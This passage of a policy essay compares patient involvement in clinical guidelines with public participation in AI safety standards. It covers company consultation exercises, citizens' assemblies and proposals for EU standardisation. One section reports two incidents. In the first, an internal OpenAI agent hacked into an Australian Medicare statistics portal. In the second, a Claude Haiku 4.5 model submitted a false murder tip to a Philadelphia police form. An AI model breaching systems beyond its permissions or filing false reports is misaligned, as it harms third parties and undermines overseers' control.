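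The researchers also learned little about priorities. Participants voted on each principle separately, which left the model to resolve conflicts between them. This is like asking patients whether they want to avoid clots and whether they want to avoid bleeds, but not which they consider worse. Voting on principles separately may be one reason the participants agreed on so much.

### What the public's list changed

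About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and clear answers, and wanted the AI to adapt to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically cover. Like the neurology patient who asked how fast he would decline, the public mostly agreed with the experts but added something useful.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories.

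The AI's answers to political questions were slightly less typical of both conservative and liberal opinion in the US. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for an impartial AI, and an AI that withholds opinions will match the public's views less closely.

The researchers could not directly test whether either model followed its constitution. The comparison is still good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model less capable, at least when the public's principles are this similar to the company's own.

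According to the 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added only one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. This is company policy, not a formal standard, but it applies to products with a huge number of users. The company had already funded outside experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes.

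OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views, because OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

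Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, gives one change that OpenAI accepted and two that it did not:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, including about a named politician or party | Adopted |
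| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards |

The adopted change mostly clarified a rule that already allowed such content. OpenAI had good reasons for caution about the other two. Ten million tailored messages could distort an election, even though a single one may be harmless. But the participants had no chance to consider this, because OpenAI showed them individual answers and did not ask them to weigh one principle against another. A group that had discussed mass persuasion for a day might have reached the same decision as OpenAI, or suggested a limit that the reviewers had not thought of.

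OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that public input is less likely to change the rules with the most authority. These include the hard safety limits that users cannot override, so the public has the least influence over the part of the document closest to a safety standard.

### Sending an AI agent instead

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have tested whether AI agents could represent people in discussions of AI policy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), they first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to write a policy on "swarms" of AI agents. The agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity. They really disagreed only when the researchers gave them a fixed budget to divide among four priorities.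 On privacy, for example, money spent on limiting government surveillance could not be spent on making companies collect less data.

In the main study, 746 people helped set such a budget in three ways. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them after an interview, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. For example, if the single AI had scored 60 for satisfaction and direct discussion 70, sending an agent would have scored 66.8.

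Even in the direct discussion, each participant was the only human in the group. The experiment therefore didn't compare agents with a meeting of people who can persuade each other.

The process was also unfair in a way that participants could not see. In almost 6,000 further simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. Influence also depended on the underlying model, so someone with a better agent or better instructions could get more of the budget.

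Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could help when a policy depends on information that companies or governments cannot share. An agent might read a classified test that its owner is not allowed to see. But the owner could not then check whether the agent argued well, and would have to trust whoever runs it. No company or government adopted the budgets that the experiment produced.

### Juries and assemblies

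Citizens' juries and assemblies involve fewer people but give them more time to discuss the issues. From September to December 2024, Ireland's IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, science and industry, convened a jury of 24 people chosen to represent the population. The jury made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A patient organisation can evidently run a public deliberation on AI, although this jury considered healthcare, not the safety of AI models in general.

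In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The University of Edinburgh held a shorter, one-day event with 99 people in spring 2026, which made recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments (*Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). Because this was a "stakeholder assembly", it is weaker evidence of what the general public wants.

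These groups could only make recommendations. National and international bodies with a formal role are still mostly proposals. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, and in July it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

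### Guidance and practice

Most developers do much less than Anthropic or OpenAI did. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared recommended practice with what developers do. It reviewed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to share decision-making power more fairly.

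They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-eight per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. So at most one in seven of those who said their system affected the public had involved the public. Thirty-two per cent said their system affected people who don't use it, such as job applicants ranked by an employer's software, and 11% had involved such people. Fifty-eight per cent had involved typical users, more than any other group of outsiders.

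Developers involved people mainly to learn what customers needed, and only 11% said they did so to give those affected some control. Most outside involvement came late, in tests of prototypes or usability. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. One recalled reporting that a vulnerable group faced serious risks, and said managers cared only about bad press.

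The survey participants were mostly men in the UK, and three-quarters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They may not be typical of developers, especially those at the largest AI companies. But the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people with an interest in it, so the true figures could be even lower. Kallina and colleagues conclude that voluntary guidance is not enough. They want the law to require developers to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed on its purpose with affected communities.

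### Participation-washing

Critics call it "participation-washing" when an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power over the decision, or does not follow up on what they said (*The Right to AI*, 2025). The organisation can then say it consulted the public, which makes its decision look more legitimate. This is close to tokenism on a guideline panel. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys and one-off consultations in the "tokenistic middle" of Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 scale that ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens get.

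Pandey and Saxena's *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined 22 documents about AI and surveillance in three American cities or counties. Public agencies generally recorded what communities told them and then used the systems largely unchanged. In Detroit, public participation on a police surveillance programme was fully documented but changed nothing. Oakland did somewhat better because it had a law on community control of police surveillance, although local organisers saw the law's exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

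Pandey and Saxena chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases cannot show how often this happens. But their explanation is plausible. Officials record comments in categories such as attendance figures and common concerns, and an objection to having the system at all doesn't fit any of them.

The company exercises had the same limitation. Anthropic's participants could propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour, but they had no obvious way to say that the company should not release the chatbot. OpenAI's exercise was even narrower, since people were asked to choose among four answers written by AI.

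The organisers can reply that they never promised to hand over control. Huang and colleagues presented their work as an experiment, and OpenAI called its own a first step with possible problems of legitimacy. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it has made many changes because of public feedback. Both companies released their participants' data, so outsiders can compare what people wanted with what the companies did. The European Commission's consultants released no similar data when they summarised comments on the Code of Practice.

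This is a good answer to the charge that the exercises were only for show, but not to the complaint about power. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The public has no vote and no right to an explanation if OpenAI rejects its views.

### Consultation, with one partial exception

OpenAI's exercise was a consultation by the definitions used for clinical guidelines. The juries and assemblies deliberated and wrote recommendations, but other people would decide whether to act on them.

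Collective Constitutional AI was closer to participation. The public proposed most of the statements, and a formula based on its votes determined which ones the researchers used for training. But the participants didn't deliberate with the developers or even with one another, and they controlled only an experimental model. Anthropic chose what to keep from the experiment in the constitution for Claude 3.

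*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, says that companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted such efforts. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which did change its rules, but fair about how limited adoption has been. None of the organisers reports that its exercise contributed to a formal AI safety standard. The clearest effects so far are one principle in Claude's constitution and some revisions to OpenAI's Model Spec, and each company remains free to reverse its changes.

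## Is exclusion from AI standards the same problem as exclusion from guideline panels?

Anyone who wants standards bodies to copy medicine is relying on an analogy. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. Clinical guidelines and AI safety standards both contain value judgements.
2. The people who bear the consequences know relevant things that the drafters don't.
3. Neither process has adequate procedures for including those people.

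The conclusion is that standards bodies should include affected people in drafting, as the better guideline developers include patients. The premises are mostly true of AI. But the conclusion also depends on two assumptions, that somebody can find the affected people and that what they know would help a committee write a general rule. Both are usually true in medicine, but in AI they are true only for some groups.

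### Earlier comparisons with medicine

Shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Davis urged people working on AI governance to learn from the HIV movement (*UK AI Safety Summit will Impact Global Health*). In the 1980s, AIDS activists demanded a say in clinical trials and global health bodies, and Davis credits them with saving millions of lives. One lesson she draws is that activists who are given a say should represent larger groups and answer to them. She also warns that private companies and foundations have had lopsided influence in global health, and expects the same in AI.

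The most detailed objection to comparing the two fields came from Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had settled on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted that these would work as well in AI, which lacks medicine's common aims, professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and strong accountability. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes much the same contrast and notes that doctors can lose their licences.

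Mittelstadt criticized codes of principles that developers interpret for themselves, not the membership of committees. His objection can even support participation, because people need representation on committees more when developers have no duty to protect them.

### How well do the premises fit AI?

The premise about value judgements is the safest. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) notes that people expect the standards to define when and how AI systems respect fundamental rights. Agreeing on principles first does not remove the judgement. Mittelstadt points out that words like "fair" have several reasonable meanings, which lead to different requirements, such as limiting the average error rate or limiting the error rate for every group. Many clauses, such as those on log file format, involve no such choice, but those on acceptable risk do.

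Affected people also know things that drafters don't. On the website of Understanding Patient Data, a British initiative on the use of health data, two NHS patients and an AI ethics lead describe four years of reviewing AI projects together. They write that patients "know the setting the AI will enter" and so can tell what would improve it.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an example from outside healthcare, the tax authority used an algorithmic fraud-detection system that disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality. Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, describes Franciska Manuputty, a single mother whom the authority falsely accused and ordered to repay €30,000. She came to rely on food banks and faced eviction. An engineer choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms could learn from her how much harm a single false alarm can do.

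She could not have told the engineer why the system picked her. Only later did the Dutch privacy regulator establish that the system took people's nationality into account, which was against the law. But patients also tend to know more about consequences than causes. The rheumatology patients didn't need to know how the drugs cause nausea to notice that it was missing from the evidence tables.

This knowledge may be more useful in AI than in medicine. Doctors often see the effects of their decisions quickly, whereas Mittelstadt notes that AI developers may never learn how their decisions affected people.

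The technical content need not be a barrier. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes a panel of 14 patients who receive training in the basics of AI and help with ethical assessments of AI tools. Michelle Mello, a professor who helped develop the programme and so is not a neutral judge, says that the patients take part meaningfully and improve the process. NICE's lay members also manage to follow health economics, which is not obviously easier to understand than AI.

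NICE has many procedures for including patients, and European standard-setting has some procedures for inclusion too. In 2023, the European Commission's draft request for AI standards called for civil society participation, according to CEPS. But these procedures rarely give affected people a share in the decision, a criticism that *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) also makes of much participatory AI.

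One project on medical AI has done better. *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative for AI* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024) presents reflections from members of the public who helped develop standards against bias in health technologies that use AI. These are a research initiative's recommendations, not formal standards, but they are probably the closest equivalent so far to a guideline with patients on the panel. The analogy is also easy to draw here because many of the people affected are patients.

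### People who don't know an AI system harmed them

A guideline developer can advertise for someone with epilepsy, but advertising is not a useful way to find people whom hiring software has wrongly rejected, because they may not know that the employer used software, let alone that it made a mistake.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs at a company, and 50 of them have a speech impairment. A tool that scores video interviews wrongly rejects 4% of all applicants, but 12% of those with an impairment. That is 40 people, including six with an impairment. If the tool had rejected people with an impairment at the same rate as everyone else, it would have rejected about two of them. None of the six can tell whether they were rejected because of the tool's bias, since all 40 receive the same email and the pattern is visible only in the company's data.

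German guideline panels have a milder version of this problem with acute conditions, because few people join a patient association after a short illness. But people who have had appendicitis at least know they had it, and so does the hospital that treated them.

The Dutch parents eventually found out what had happened, and some spoke publicly. A scandal can turn scattered individuals into a group with shared experience, but only after the harm is done. Until then, a committee has to rely on organisations for people likely to be affected, such as a charity for people who stammer. The charity could explain why its members pause during an interview, but it may not know how the software scores a pause.

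### Drafters without a duty of care

Doctors on a guideline panel have their own interests, but they also have a professional duty to put patients first. Mittelstadt argues that AI development has no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first, and that companies' main duties are to their shareholders. Hospitals and drug companies face financial pressure too, but he thinks the similarity is superficial because strict rules stop them from sacrificing patients' health to profit. Since he wrote, the AI Act has narrowed this gap by setting requirements for high-risk systems. But a company that must keep its system's error rate below a limit still has no duty of loyalty to any particular job applicant.

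This affects how much public members can achieve on a committee. When the neurology patient explained that he needed to plan his life, the doctors had little reason to resist, because they gave up almost nothing by asking a better question. A company may understand a consumer advocate perfectly and still oppose a stricter limit that its product would fail. Mittelstadt describes ethical decisions without a shared goal as competitive rather than cooperative. When decisions are competitive, an advocate needs allies and some power to delay the text, as well as good information.

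The medical equivalent of JTC 21 would be a panel on which drug companies held many of the seats and helped decide how safe their own drugs had to be. Davis gives an example of self-regulation going badly in global health. Before Covid-19, countries assessed their own readiness for a pandemic, and the United States and the UK ranked themselves highly but performed badly when one came. Writing a standard differs from assessing one's own work, but the temptation to be lenient is similar.

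So the comparison with medicine is least accurate where the need for outside voices is greatest.

### Advice and law

A doctor who thinks a guideline is wrong for a particular patient can depart from it, and the patient can refuse the treatment. People assessed by an AI system often have neither protection. If a harmonised standard permits a high error rate for people with speech impairments, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, and an applicant cannot ask for a different threshold. Mistakes in a standard are therefore harder to correct case by case than mistakes in a guideline, so the committee has good reason to hear from the people affected before it finishes the text.

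Deciding how many people an AI system may wrongly reject is not a purely technical matter. If a committee were only filling in the technical details of the AI Act, there would be a strong argument against adding another layer of representation, because elected politicians passed the Act.

The legal difference is also smaller in practice than on paper. American legislators and insurers turned the CDC's voluntary advice on opioids into limits that patients could not avoid. A company, meanwhile, need not follow a harmonised standard if it meets the law's requirements another way.

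### A health portal and a police form

Hiring tools and fraud detectors are designed to assess people, but in two incidents in 2026, AI systems affected organisations that had nothing to do with the systems' tasks.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice it.

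Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the delay in reporting "utterly unacceptable" but said the impact was relatively minor because the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

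Although this happened in a health system, patients would have had little special knowledge to contribute. The agency's security staff had the useful experience, and could have told standards writers that a company reporting a break-in should phone a named contact. A standard that covered only products on the market would not have applied to an internal agent, whoever had helped write it.

The other incident happened on 18 July, when Anthropic was having its Claude Haiku 4.5 model make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page requesting information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description" in the area. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or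 submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it among cases with "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their own checks had limited the effect, but spoke of "grieving families" and called the delay unacceptable.

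A murder victim's relatives could have explained what a false lead does to a family, and a detective could have pointed out that submitting a form can do harm even if it doesn't look destructive. But nobody would have known to invite them, because the pages were random and the next form might have belonged to a tax office or a child protection service.

Standards writers can still list the places where a false report would do the most harm, and police and emergency service associations could help. But the associations' representatives would contribute professional expertise, much as a hospital manager does on a guideline panel, and would not be in the position of a patient.

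### When nobody knows how often the harm occurs

Guideline panels often have trials that estimate a treatment's benefits and harms. Evidence about AI is usually thinner, and Mittelstadt notes that developers cannot reliably predict the effects of their own design choices. Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same day that it told the Philadelphia police what Haiku 4.5 had done.

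When evidence is weak, knowing what affected people value may not be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a benefits agency could raise its threshold for flagging a claim as suspicious. Each year, it would miss 200 more frauds and prevent between 10 and 100 false accusations. A former victim persuades the committee that one false accusation is as bad as ten missed frauds. On the high estimate, the change prevents harm equal to 1,000 missed frauds, which clearly outweighs the 200 additional ones. On the low estimate, it prevents harm equal to only 100, so the agency should leave the threshold alone. The committee has accepted the victim's view of the harms but still cannot decide, because it doesn't know how many false accusations the change would prevent.

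The American College of Rheumatology's patient panel understood this problem, and wanted at least moderate-quality evidence before it voted. AI committees can seldom wait for such evidence, so they have to rely more on judgement. That is a reason to include affected people, but it also makes it easier for a committee to base its decision on one vivid story. Some of what affected people know will stay useful even though software changes every few months. For example, a false accusation of fraud will probably harm a family in much the same way in ten years' time.

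### Risks to everyone

An AI model that helped terrorists to start a pandemic, or that escaped human control, could affect almost everyone. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so no group can bring experience of one to a committee the way patients bring experience of illness to a guideline panel. Survivors of an earlier pandemic could describe the consequences but would have no special insight into how likely AI is to cause the next one.

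Such risks still involve value judgements, including how much attention they deserve. Davis asked whose security the 2023 summit put first. She feared that its focus on existential threats would distract governments from discrimination and surveillance, which already harmed women, minorities and people in poorer countries. She saw a parallel in health policy that protects rich countries from foreign pandemics while neglecting everyone else's health systems. Loss of control is harder to treat as a distraction after a year in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. But her question about priorities is still fair, because money and expertise spent on one kind of risk are not available for another.

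Everyone has a claim to help answer that question, and a cross-section of the public is better placed to do so than any group chosen for its experience. Medicine makes a similar distinction. *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes lay members on committees that control access to data, patient and public involvement groups, and citizens' forums as complementary. A patient group knows about the illness, while a forum can say what the wider public would accept.

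### Which groups resemble patients?

The analogy therefore has to be judged group by group.

| Group | Can a committee find them? | What they know that drafters may not | Analogy with patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose care involves AI | Yes, through clinics and charities | What an error or delay means for their health | Strong |
| Workers whom AI monitors or directs | Yes, often through unions | How the system works in daily use | Fairly strong |
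| Users of general chatbots | Yes, but they are very varied | Particular needs, such as those of blind users | Strong for some groups, weak for users in general |
| Communities that AI assesses or watches | Sometimes, often only after a scandal | What a wrong decision costs | Strong once they know, weak before |
| Bystanders, such as the Philadelphia police | Rarely in advance | How their own institution works | Weak |
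| The general public, for catastrophic risks | Yes, by random selection | Nothing special, but they have a stake | Absent |

For patients, even the methods of participation carry over from guidelines to AI. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that lessons from involving patients in other research apply most directly before development begins, when researchers decide what to build and which outcomes matter. Guideline panels also need patients most at the equivalent stage.

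A union can negotiate with the employer that buys AI software, and its members can threaten to strike, whereas a patient on a guideline panel can only persuade. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, include collective bargaining among the models of participation they find in other fields, mostly in Indian law on land, forests and labour. But a union may do little for job applicants, who aren't yet members, and a standard for testing software cannot protect someone whose employer replaces the whole department with that software.

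Communities may need more power than guideline panels give patients. Jauhar and colleagues describe a 2013 Indian law under which a private company that wants land for a public purpose may need the consent of 80% of the affected families. No guideline panel gives patients anything close to that, perhaps because a patient can still refuse the treatment. Residents can't individually refuse facial recognition that the police use on their streets, so a collective veto makes more sense for them. But they would need that veto over the city or the police force, because a standards committee decides how accurate the software must be, and residents may care more about whether the police should have it at all.

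## Which of medicine's mechanisms would work for AI safety standards?

Most of medicine's mechanisms could work for AI safety standards, though many would need adapting. The table shows how well ten of them would work for Europe's harmonised standards, which have legal effect and a known procedure that legislators and standards bodies could amend. "Transfers" means a standards body could copy the mechanism with little change.

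| Mechanism | What makes it work in medicine | Does this hold in AI? | What would have to change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved voting seats | The panel that discusses the evidence also decides | No, national bodies vote on the text | CEN and CENELEC's voting rules | Does not transfer; reserve drafting seats instead |
| Open recruitment | Patients know they have the condition | Only for some groups | Entry through national bodies, often for a fee | Transfers with changes |
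| Payment and training | The developer pays members and teaches them its methods | Yes, if someone funds it | Terms of EU grants | Transfers |
| Declared interests | The developer collects and publishes declarations | Yes, but many members have a conflict | Registration form and confidentiality rules | Transfers with changes |
| Input on the scope | The developer fixes the scope early and rarely reopens it | Yes, through the Commission's request | Who comments on a draft request | Transfers |
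| Separate panels | Panel members see the same evidence as the main group | Only if they may see drafts | Limits on sharing working documents | Transfers with changes |
| Online Delphi | Participants can judge a recommendation from experience | For choices about harm, not for most technical clauses | Limits on sharing working documents | Transfers with changes |
| Published replies to comments | The developer must answer every organisation | Yes, editors already prepare replies | Publication of the replies | Transfers |
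| Reporting checklist | Developers use it and readers can check it (rare so far) | Partly, since standards bodies already report on inclusion | Contents of their reports | Transfers |
| Quality label | Developers want the label and someone checks their claims | Companies want the presumption of conformity, but nobody checks inclusion against a minimum | Conditions for citing a standard in the Official Journal | Transfers with changes |

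### Seats where the drafting happens

NICE's lay members take part in both discussions and decisions, whereas at CEN and CENELEC experts draft the standards and national bodies vote on them. Giving consumers a vote would require rewriting the constitutions of both private organisations, and a single vote alongside those of large countries would seldom change a result. Reserved seats for consumers in the working groups that draft the standards would be easier to obtain and probably more useful.

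Consumers and workers already have a similar role in other technical standards. According to ECOS, the Annex III organisations that represent them can join any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group without applying. In working groups, their experts have the same rights as other experts. The organisations can also give a formal opinion on a draft at the public enquiry or the final vote, but it does not count as a vote.

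Representation is less consistent at the national level, where the voting takes place. In a review of Europe's national standards bodies, 57% permanently included small firms and groups such as consumers in their governing or advisory bodies, while 27% had no such measures. A consumer advocate may therefore achieve more by persuading a national mirror committee than by giving an opinion at the European level.

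At the international level, ISO has a consumer policy committee, but it doesn't write standards. In January 2025, the consumer organisation ANEC had 25 liaisons at ISO, which let it comment on drafts, and seven at IEC. The trade union confederation ETUC had 14 at ISO and none at IEC. Access to a committee doesn't guarantee that an organisation can change its standards.

A small rule change would make the formal opinion more valuable. If an Annex III organisation opposes a draft, the working group should have to answer in writing before the national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC should publish both the opinion and the answer. Medical societies in Germany already have a similar right to publish their dissent.

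### Recruiting by exposure

Most people wrongly rejected by hiring software don't know it, but they know whether they have recorded a video interview for a job in the past two years. A standards body could therefore recruit people who have been exposed to a type of system, whether or not it harmed them. This works less well for software that ranks CVs, because applicants may not know that an employer used it, and it does not work at all for bystanders.

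Recruits also need a way to join without paying a membership fee. The simplest is for an Annex III organisation, which already has the right to join, to nominate them as its experts. They would still need to be free to disagree with that organisation, as NICE's lay members are free to disagree with the charities they belong to.

Payment matters even more in standards work than in medicine. ECOS points out that companies treat their experts' hours as an investment, because a standard can help them sell products. Consumer groups and unions have nothing to sell, so they cannot earn back what they spend. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society, calls for funding, training and simpler access for these groups. EU grants already pay for organisations' work and could also cover individuals' fees, childcare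 and interpreters.

Experienced participants should be trained as well as newcomers. ECOS wants the European Commission to consider funding training materials on inclusion for national standards bodies and technical experts. These materials would serve the same purpose as NICE's induction for chairs.

### What standards bodies could publish now

JTC 21 could copy NICE's disclosure rules, even though it cannot exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. Every expert would declare their employer, and consultants would also declare the clients they represent.

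The European Ombudsman could only ask for more transparency, but legislators can now require it. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the 2012 one. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal includes transparency and accountability requirements and would strengthen standards bodies' duty to ensure effective participation by civil society, academia, public authorities and small firms. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, and could add a duty to declare employers and clients.

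Publishing replies to comments would take even less work, because JTC 21 already prepares them. The replies would reveal little of the text that standards bodies want to sell, since people can already read and comment on the draft during the public enquiry. The Guidelines International Network advises guideline developers to publish both comments and responses, or at least to offer a summary on request.

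A reporting checklist would also be easy to add to the six-monthly reports that CEN and CENELEC send the Commission. It could require them to state how many affected people took part, at which stages, whether they were paid, and what changed as a result. The checklist won't get people involved by itself, but nobody can enforce a minimum level of participation without it.

### Settling the harms before the limits

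The Commission's request sets out what a harmonised standard must cover, as the scope does for a NICE guideline. The Commission already consults the Annex III organisations before making a request, so the main change needed is to consult a wider group of people. *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, by the consumer organisation ANEC, argues that legislators must define the essential requirements and that requests must be clear and complete before work begins. If a request mentions only "risks to fundamental rights", the working group has to choose which harms to count. Naming a specific harm, such as the wrongful rejection of disabled applicants, would leave the group to work out how to measure and reduce it.

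A separate panel could comment on the draft request, and again once there is a text to discuss. Its members would need to see working documents, which are currently supposed to stay within the participating organisations. An exception for people who sign a confidentiality agreement would be enough, as long as the panel's conclusions are public.

An online Delphi can reach more people, but someone must first turn the technical draft into statements they can rate. Few job applicants have a view on the format of an error log, whereas many could rate a statement such as "A developer should test the software on people who stammer, even if few of them apply." Whoever writes these statements has a lot of influence over the answers, so the affected people in the working group should approve the wording before the Delphi begins.

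### Making legal status depend on inclusion

In Germany, guidelines without patients still got into the register's top class. A label only improves participation if someone is willing to withhold it.

Harmonised standards carry a much more valuable label, the presumption of conformity. The Commission could refuse to cite a standard in the Official Journal unless affected people had helped set its scope, draft it and deal with comments. The law would need to make this participation a condition of citation, and each standardisation request would need to set a minimum level of participation that outsiders could check.

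ANEC wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for deciding whether standards comply with EU law and to set up a permanent team to assess them. The team would include experts on consumers, accessibility and social impact as well as lawyers and engineers. It could also check the record of participation.

The Commission would do better to check for the panel just before the public enquiry, when the working group can still fix the problem if there isn't one. Once the standard is finished, refusing to cite it would waste years of work and leave companies without the text they need, so officials would be under great pressure to overlook a missing panel.

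### An illustrative standard for AI in hiring

This example is invented. The daily rate is NICE's, and the idea of preparing a larger group and then seating a few of its members comes from the Quebec trial. The other numbers are assumptions.

A working group of 30 has 24 months to write a standard on managing the risks of AI in hiring. The standard covers software that ranks CVs or scores video interviews. Six of the seats are for affected people and organisations that represent them.

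An open advertisement seeks ten people who have recently applied for jobs through software that scores applicants, and five recruiters who use it. Public employment services, university careers offices, unions and disability charities circulate the advertisement in three countries. At least five of the ten job applicants must have a disability or an accent that could affect how the software scores them. Staff check volunteers' eligibility, then choose at random within these categories so that confident speakers don't have an advantage.

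These 15 people form a panel, which elects two applicants and one recruiter to the working group. The other three seats go to ETUC, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit, which are all already active in AI standards (European Commission, 2025). Equality bodies and auditors are particularly useful because they can see patterns that no single applicant would notice.

Under Germany's 75% rule, blocking a recommendation in a group of 30 would take eight votes, so six members could not do it alone. But standards groups work by consensus, so six members who agreed would be hard to ignore.

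The work has five stages:

1. **Months 1–3.** The technical members write an outline with their own list of harms and limits. The panel spends a day on preparation and ranks harms without seeing the outline. The group then uses both lists to settle the scope.
2. **Months 4–12.** The group drafts the standard, and the panel meets twice to discuss it. In between, 100 other applicants and recruiters take part in an online Delphi on the most disputed choices.
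3. **Months 13–15.** CEN and CENELEC hold the public enquiry after the Commission has checked the record of participation.
4. **Months 16–21.** The group revises the text. The panel meets once more to discuss the proposed replies to comments, which the group then publishes.
5. **Months 22–24.** National bodies vote, and an outside assessor tests whether participation changed the text.

The panel may ask for things that a standard shouldn't contain. The EESC insists that standards must not regulate or interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. If the recruiters want employers to negotiate with unions before buying the software, the group should pass the request to legislators and explain why the standard leaves it out. The standard can still require developers to test the software with recruiters.

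One of the hardest choices concerns error rates. Suppose the panel persuades the group that the software must not wrongly reject more than 5% of qualified applicants in any population, including people with speech impairments. The group must then decide how many test interviews a developer needs. With only 50 interviews from qualified applicants with speech impairments, the developer fails if the software wrongly rejects three or more of them.

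| True error rate of the software | Chance of failing with 50 test interviews | Chance of failing with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (within the limit) | 32% | About 5% |
| 8% (over the limit) | 77% | Almost 100% |

With 50 interviews, acceptable software fails about a third of the time, and software that is clearly too inaccurate passes almost a quarter of the time. A thousand interviews would prevent most of these errors, but a small developer may struggle to find that many people with speech impairments, and each of them has to give up time. Once the engineers have calculated the chance of each error, the applicants can help decide which is worse and how much testing is reasonable to ask of people like them.

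### What the example costs

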